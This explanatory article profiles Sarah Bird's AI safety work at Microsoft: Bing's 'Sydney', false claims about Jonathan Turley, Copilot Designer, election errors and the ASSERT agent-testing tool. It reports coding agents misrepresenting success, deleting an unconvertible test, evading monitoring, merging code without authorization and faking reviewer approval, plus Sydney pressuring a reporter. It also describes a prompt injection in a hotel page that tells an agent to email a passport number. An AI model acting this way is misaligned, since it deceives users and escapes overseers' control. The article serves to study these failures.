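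Microsoft opened the chatbot on February 7 to people from a waiting list. Within days, some of them encountered "Sydney", a persona that appeared in conversations of 15 or more questions and told users that it loved them. It tried to persuade Kevin Roose, a reporter for the *New York Times*, to leave his wife, and he compared it to a moody teenager. The chatbot responded to other users with swearing and hate speech.

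In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn Tay, an earlier chatbot, within 16 hours of its launch because of its offensive posts. This time the company kept the product running and changed it. On February 17, it said on the Bing blog that very long chats could confuse the model, and it limited users to 5 questions per conversation and 50 per day. The cap was crude, but it kept conversations well short of the length at which Sydney tended to appear. Microsoft began to relax the limits a few days later. Meanwhile, Bird's team went through examples from users every day, looked for patterns and adjusted the system, including the system prompt. Bird told CTech in August that her team was still working with researchers and linguists on how humanlike a chatbot should be.

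In April, Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, was falsely accused of sexual harassment. A colleague had asked ChatGPT which law professors had been accused of it, and the answer named Turley. It described an incident on a trip to Alaska with Georgetown University students and cited a *Washington Post* article. Neither the trip nor the article existed, and Turley had never taught at Georgetown. He wrote a column about the accusation in *USA Today*. When the *Post* investigated, ChatGPT refused to answer the question, but Bing repeated the accusation and cited Turley's column as a source.

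Bing's answer was false even though it linked to a real source. Turley's column described the accusation in order to deny it, so a check only for whether the accusation appeared in the source could have passed the answer. Catching the error would require recognizing that Turley was quoting a falsehood.

Bird told CTech that Bing Chat "was not fully tested until it reached the users", but that her team had designed it from the start for rapid changes. She was "very happy with the outcome" because the team could adapt quickly to every issue it found. That defense is reasonable for Sydney, where a cap on questions dealt with most of the problem in about ten days. It is weaker for Turley, because a later fix doesn't reach people who have already read the false claim that he harassed his students. He also had nobody to ask for a correction, which is why he wrote the column.

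### Does safety work slow a release?

Bird says this is probably the question people ask her most, and she calls it "a false trade off". Her argument has two parts.

Adding safety work after a product is built delays its release, but doing the two side by side need not. Microsoft had a head start because it already ran large-scale safety systems for its generative AI products before ChatGPT came out. Bird gives GitHub Copilot as an example. When new products arrived, her team adapted those systems to new risks instead of starting from scratch.

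In *FYAI*, a Microsoft interview before the 2025 South by Southwest festival, Bird called safety issues "a measure of quality". A chatbot that regularly makes mistakes, or an AI system that strays from its task, seems unfinished to customers. A company can ship faster by skipping safety work, she said, but people won't want the result.

Some customers support her point about timing. South Australia's education department used Azure AI Content Safety in EdChat, its chatbot for schools. In Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*, a department official said they couldn't have moved as fast without it. The claim comes from Microsoft's own publicity, but it makes sense because a school system that can rent a filter doesn't have to build one.

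Existing tools save time only on harms that a company already knows about. Programmers can review GitHub Copilot's code before they use it, so work on Copilot gives a team little practice with a chatbot like Bing Chat, which could declare its love after 15 questions. Working in parallel doesn't help either if a serious problem turns up just before the release date, because the company again has to choose between delaying the product and shipping it with the problem.

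The quality argument works best when the person harmed is the customer. Bird expects customers to complain about bad products and demand better ones. But Turley was harmed by answers to other people's questions, and he couldn't take his business elsewhere.

### Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board on March 6, 2024, about Copilot Designer, the company's image generator. According to CNBC, Jones didn't work on the product but had been testing it since December. It had generated violent and sexualized images, pictures of teenagers with assault rifles, and scenes of underage drinking. He wrote that even a plain request for a picture of a car accident sometimes returned a sexualized image of a woman. He had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards.

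Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had internal channels for reporting and fixing such problems. Jones said he had already reported his findings internally, and that the company had referred him to OpenAI, which made the underlying model. Two days after its first story, CNBC found that Copilot Designer now refused some of the requests Jones had complained about, though others still produced disturbing pictures.

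Like a red team's findings, most of Jones's images show what can happen but not how often. The car accident example is more worrying because nobody was trying to provoke a harmful result. The timing also looks bad for Microsoft, because Jones had raised the problem for about three months, yet some of the blocks appeared within days of the press coverage. This doesn't refute Bird's claim that early safety work needn't delay a launch. But withdrawing a released product when its safeguards fall short has real drawbacks, and Microsoft chose to keep Copilot Designer available while it adjusted the filters.

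### Copilot's election answers

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a more recent study, which tested seven AI products, including Copilot, on ordinary questions from popular Google autocomplete searches. Gardner reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About one in four of Copilot's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT.

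These rates reflect everyday use better than a defect rate from inputs that testers wrote to provoke failures. They are rough, though, because Gardner's announcement doesn't give the number of voting answers from each product. If a product gave 100 answers and one in four was wrong, its true error rate could be from about 17% to 35%. Still, ChatGPT's result suggests that a much lower error rate was possible at the time.

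More caution also has drawbacks. Across the products, 32% of the voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A voter who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere, but may not find the information in time.

When Microsoft released its correction feature in 2024, The Decoder noted that the company's AI search had already given false information about elections. As with the refund problem, an answer about voting rules can match its source perfectly and still be wrong because the source is outdated. Microsoft also can't count on customers to complain about these errors, as Bird's quality argument assumes they will. People ask about a deadline because they don't know it, so they may not notice that the answer is wrong until they have missed it.

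In NPR's November 2026 story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Asking Copilot October's questions again and checking its answers against the current rules would show how much they had improved.

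## Testing and supervising AI agents

If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline, the mistake does no harm until the voter relies on it. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps with tools such as search or email, so it can act on its own mistakes. For example, if it books the wrong flight, the traveler may not find out until after the purchase.

Bird told Pioneers of AI how agents change her team's work. Attacks on a chatbot mostly come from the user or from search results, but an attack on an agent can come through any tool it calls. For example, a hotel's web page might contain hidden text telling the agent to email the customer's passport number to a stranger. Prompt Shields checks for such text, but an agent can also get confused and drift from its task without an attack. Bird also said that many AI systems still rely on a person reading each output, while the appeal of an agent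 is that nobody has to.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it finishes a 10-step task without a mistake 90% of the time and a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Real agents notice and fix some of their errors, so these figures overstate the problem. But a person who sees only the final result will have trouble spotting the errors that remain.

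Bird said that checking every output an agent produces "would defeat the point with automation". She proposes moving human oversight to other points. During development, people should test an agent until they have good reason to trust it with a longer task. While it runs, the agent should ask the user or a system administrator for approval before any high-stakes step.

Approval requests work only if people read them. Bird worries that users will click through them as they do with cookie notices. She pointed to Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research project for testing ways to keep users informed without overwhelming them. Someone also has to decide which steps are high-stakes. Sending an email can be trivial or disastrous depending on its contents, so a rule requiring approval for every email will produce many pointless requests.

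That means relying mostly on testing, and many companies may not do any. Anushree Verma of the research firm Gartner says that 99% of organizations do not evaluate their agents before deploying them, according to *Microsoft Unveils Open Source Framework to Automate AI Agent Testing*.

### How ASSERT works

On June 2, 2026, Microsoft released ASSERT (Adaptive Spec-driven Scoring for Evaluation and Regression Testing), a free tool for testing agents. Bird has spoken publicly for the tool, but the acknowledgements credit her colleagues with building it, including Wallach, Chouldechova and Magooda. They also list Mehrnoosh Sameki, a product manager. Her conference biography for *From Intent to Enforcement* (Sameki, 2026) calls her a co-founder of Fairlearn.

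Like the 2023 measurement framework, ASSERT has one model play the user and another act as the judge. In 2023, experts wrote the definitions and the test templates. ASSERT drafts these itself from a rule in plain language, and it examines what the agent did as well as what it replied. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* demonstrates the process on a travel planner that can search flights and hotels, check the weather and travel warnings, and check a plan against a budget:

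1. The developer writes the rule. The planner must use the right tools, keep to the budget and not invent prices. It must not stereotype travelers, obey instructions hidden in search results or agree to a bad plan. ASSERT expands this into a detailed specification with definitions and edge cases.
2. From the specification, ASSERT lists permitted and forbidden behaviors. The developer or a policy expert can edit the list.
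3. ASSERT generates test cases that vary the type of traveler and the type of trip, such as an elderly couple on a budget weekend or a business traveler in an emergency. Some are single requests and others are conversations of up to six turns.
4. The planner handles each case while ASSERT records every tool call, its result and the steps in between.
5. The judge scores each run. It gives a reason, the rule that the reason rests on, and the turn or action that decided the verdict.

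The recording matters because a reply can look fine even when the process behind it was bad. Suppose a user asks for a weekend in Lisbon for under $900, and the planner offers one for $870. If the recording shows no hotel search, the planner must have made up part of the price.

The editing in the second step also matters, because ASSERT may generate no tests for a behavior that is left out at this stage. The planner's list on ASSERT's website has one permitted behavior and five forbidden ones, including fabricating prices and skipping the budget check. It doesn't include stereotyping, which the written rule forbids, though the website may show only part of the list.

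### Why one score is not enough

Microsoft ran the planner on five test cases. It broke a rule in three (60%) and refused a reasonable request in two (40%). If the developers averaged these into a failure rate of 50%, they might respond by making the planner more cautious. It might then break a rule in two cases and refuse a reasonable request in three, leaving the average at 50%. Separate scores let them see that the planner is too lax in some situations and too strict in others.

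The percentages mean little, because with two failures in five cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The example's settings also have GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as the default and specify no other model for the judge.

*One requirement, many failure paths*, a later Microsoft demonstration, shows more clearly why the two scores matter. It describes a bank's support agent that had to verify a person's authorization before reading or changing sensitive records. The check worked for deposit accounts, but the code for loans, brokerage records and client records, which were added later, never called it. The agent broke the rule on 8% of 72 test requests. A stricter system prompt reduced this to 6%, and a fixed rule covering all the services reduced it to zero. The Agent Control Specification, a companion standard that Microsoft released on the same day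 as ASSERT, sets out how developers can place such checks at points where a running agent might fail.

The bank's agent also complied with people who claimed authority without proving it. No field in the data separates such a request from a legitimate one, so Microsoft tried a stricter prompt and then a classifier on 120 new cases. Both reduced violations to zero, so counting violations alone would have shown no difference between them. But the agent had mishandled 27% of legitimate requests before either change, and that rate stayed the same with the classifier and rose to 47% with the stricter prompt.

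Even the better version fails many honest customers. Microsoft says the cases are synthetic and do not show how common these failures are in real use.

### The research behind the first step

All the later stages depend on the specification. ASSERT's method for writing it comes from *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026), a paper by Agarwal, Sheng, Wallach and others at Microsoft Research and Cornell. They wanted to make it easier to turn a vague idea such as "hate" into something a team can measure, because teams often skip that work.

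Their specifications consist of patterns with slots to fill. One pattern for hateful rhetoric covers text that refers to a *target group* and conveys a *hate expression* toward it. In a shortened version, the first slot has four options, such as religion, and the second has three: slurs, negative stereotypes and dehumanizing comparisons. That gives 12 combinations to test. Each option should have a definition precise enough that two people would apply it the same way.

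Agarwal and colleagues tried two ways of having a model write such a specification. The first used a single detailed prompt. In the second, which ASSERT follows, a research agent surveys the literature, then several models acting as a panel of experts propose examples, and finally one model drafts the specification while another criticizes it.

Two experts scored the results from 1 to 5, one for hateful rhetoric and the other for "digital empathy", the empathy a chatbot conveys. The elaborate method got a 1 for clarity on both concepts, while the simple prompt got a 1 on hateful rhetoric and a 4 on empathy. Specifications that the researchers had adapted from earlier academic papers scored 1 and 2, so the difficulty of the task may partly explain the low scores. The main advantage of the elaborate method was that it left a record of its reasoning for people to check.

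The experts often found that a slot's definition didn't match its options. For "target group", the definition included some characteristics that were missing from the options, and the options included migration status, which wasn't in the definition. A tool that builds its tests from the options would skip the groups missing from them without anyone noticing.

Different specifications also divided the same idea differently. The researchers labeled a set of texts under two specifications at a time, then checked how well one set of labels predicted the other. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than knowing how common each label is, the scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.51. An agent's failure rate could therefore depend a good deal on which specification the team used.

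This small study covered only two concepts, and both experts were co-authors. It did not test whether the specifications improve later scoring. The researchers call the output a starting point for people to refine, so teams using ASSERT need a person to review the specification, even though the software will run without that review.

### How well Microsoft validated ASSERT

Microsoft did test the next step, turning the specification into test cases, by comparing ASSERT with an in-house method that generated tests more directly from the same written description. The comparison covered three target models and five behaviors: social scoring, sycophancy, staying on task, following rules for tool use, and unsafe health advice.

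ASSERT's tests covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behavior and turned up about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting. They separated stronger from weaker systems more than four times as well. About half as many produced the same behavior from every model, which is useful because such tests can't help anyone choose between models. Microsoft also counted about twice as many distinct kinds of failure, but treats that figure as a rough indication because the failure labels were unstable.

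These results suggest that spelling out the rule first helps. The size of the benefit is harder to judge because Microsoft published ratios without the numbers behind them. Coverage 1.2 times as high could mean a rise from 50% to 60% or from 80% to 96%. Microsoft also doesn't explain how it defined the full range of intended behavior. If it used ASSERT's own list, ASSERT had an advantage.

To check the judges, Microsoft had people review a sample of cases across more than 10 behaviors. The judges typically agreed with people 80% to 90% of the time. People agreed with each other about 90% of the time, so the judges were fairly close to the practical limit. The 2023 paper gave no figure for agreement between people.

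But when failures are rare, simple agreement with people can make a judge look better than it is. If 10% of runs break a rule, a judge that passes every run agrees with people 90% of the time and catches no violations. Microsoft did not publish the share of real violations that its judges caught. It warns that judges can be unreliable on subtle or specialized rules, and that some are stricter than others.

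Subject experts also reviewed 15 of the test sets ASSERT generated and found them generally well aligned with the intended policies. The review provides little evidence about situations that the tests left out and the reviewers didn't think of.

### Adoption and real use

As of early December 2026, nobody outside Microsoft appears to have published a test of ASSERT's accuracy. Several software companies have connected their products to it. LiteLLM, which gives developers access to many models through one service, announced its integration in June. The partners' endorsements show that the companies find the tool convenient, but the endorsements contain no measurements. ASSERT sends no usage data to Microsoft by default, which is good for privacy but makes adoption hard to measure.

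The clearest sign of ASSERT's adoption comes from Microsoft itself, which announced a preview of safety evaluators built on ASSERT for its Foundry platform on November 18. The evaluators give separate results for forbidden actions and for failures to take permitted ones.

Microsoft also lets programmers test an agent, add a control and test again with a single command. *Microsoft открыла инструмент, который находит дыры и риски в ИИ-агентах* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a news report in Russian, describes Microsoft's demonstration with a billing agent. At first the agent gave out another customer's record in 12 of 40 relevant conversations, or 30%. With a control added, the rate was 5.9%, and the agent refused no legitimate requests. The test cases were supposed to stay the same, but 5.9% is impossible with 40 conversations, since 2 would be 5% and 3 would be 7.5%. It fits 2 out of 34, so perhaps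 fewer conversations counted as relevant the second time, in which case the two rates are not strictly comparable.

Testing an agent can cause damage, because an agent being tested on whether it will delete customer records may actually delete them. ASSERT's *Concepts* tells developers to use artificial data, restricted passwords and systems cut off from the live product. These precautions also make the test less realistic.

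In real use, AI agents fail in ways that a developer might not think to write a rule about. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents for the research group Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't convert. Others merged code without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

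A user who read only the final summary would have believed these agents. Recording each step makes it possible to catch such failures, which supports ASSERT's design. The number of runs also matters. If a failure occurs in 2% of runs, a 5-run test has about a 10% chance of showing it at least once, and a 72-run test has a 77% chance.

Bird describes ASSERT as a tool for use during development, right after release, and then continuously as people's behavior changes. Foundry can now also turn a reviewer's complaint about one real conversation into a test for the next version. For example, if a refund reply left out the 30-day deadline, the new test checks that the reply includes it. In *Continuous improvement of agents and the evolution of evaluations*, a Microsoft article from December 3, Jaloza (2026) likewise calls for experts in each field to keep refining the criteria. People then spend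 less time reading outputs and more time deciding what makes an output good.

### Bird's views on more capable AI

In 2025 Cristina Criddle of the *Financial Times* interviewed Bird about generative AI and artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks. Bird said that generative AI differs from earlier AI because it understands people's language and jargon, so it could become a bridge to other complex systems. According to the headline, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Microsoft’s Sarah Bird*, "core pieces" of general intelligence were still missing. The introduction gave an understanding of the physical world as an example. That wording is the newspaper's summary, not a quotation from Bird.

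AI has advanced a great deal since then. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In the sessions Zhang examined a year later, agents rewrote and merged code in real software projects. But neither task requires much grasp of the physical world, so neither shows whether AI can now handle the newspaper's example.

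At the end of the Pioneers of AI interview, the host asked Bird what it means to be human in a world of AI. Bird answered that connecting with people still feels different from connecting with an AI system. She welcomed research and art on the subject, and added, "I don't see it as creating some existential risk for us." She called AI a tool with many risks that people have to address. The episode is undated, but the host mentions Elon Musk's August 2025 announcement of Macrohard as recent.

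The remark is weak evidence of Bird's views on catastrophe, because nobody had asked her whether AI could cause human extinction, and "it" may refer to the question of human identity. In the same interview she brought up the red team's work on chemical and biological weapons.

By June 2026 Bird was arguing for some limits on access to the most powerful models. According to Mukherjee's write-up, she told the CAIO Connect podcast that it is important for innovation to be open, so that anyone can contribute and inspect the work, but she favored offering those models "in a more controlled way".

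These positions are compatible if companies publish their testing tools and offer the most dangerous models only through a service they can monitor. Companies could then cut off access if necessary, which they can't do once people have downloaded a model. This arrangement limits outside researchers, who can run ASSERT on a closed model's replies but can't examine the model itself. Mukherjee's account includes no threshold for when a model becomes too powerful to release openly.
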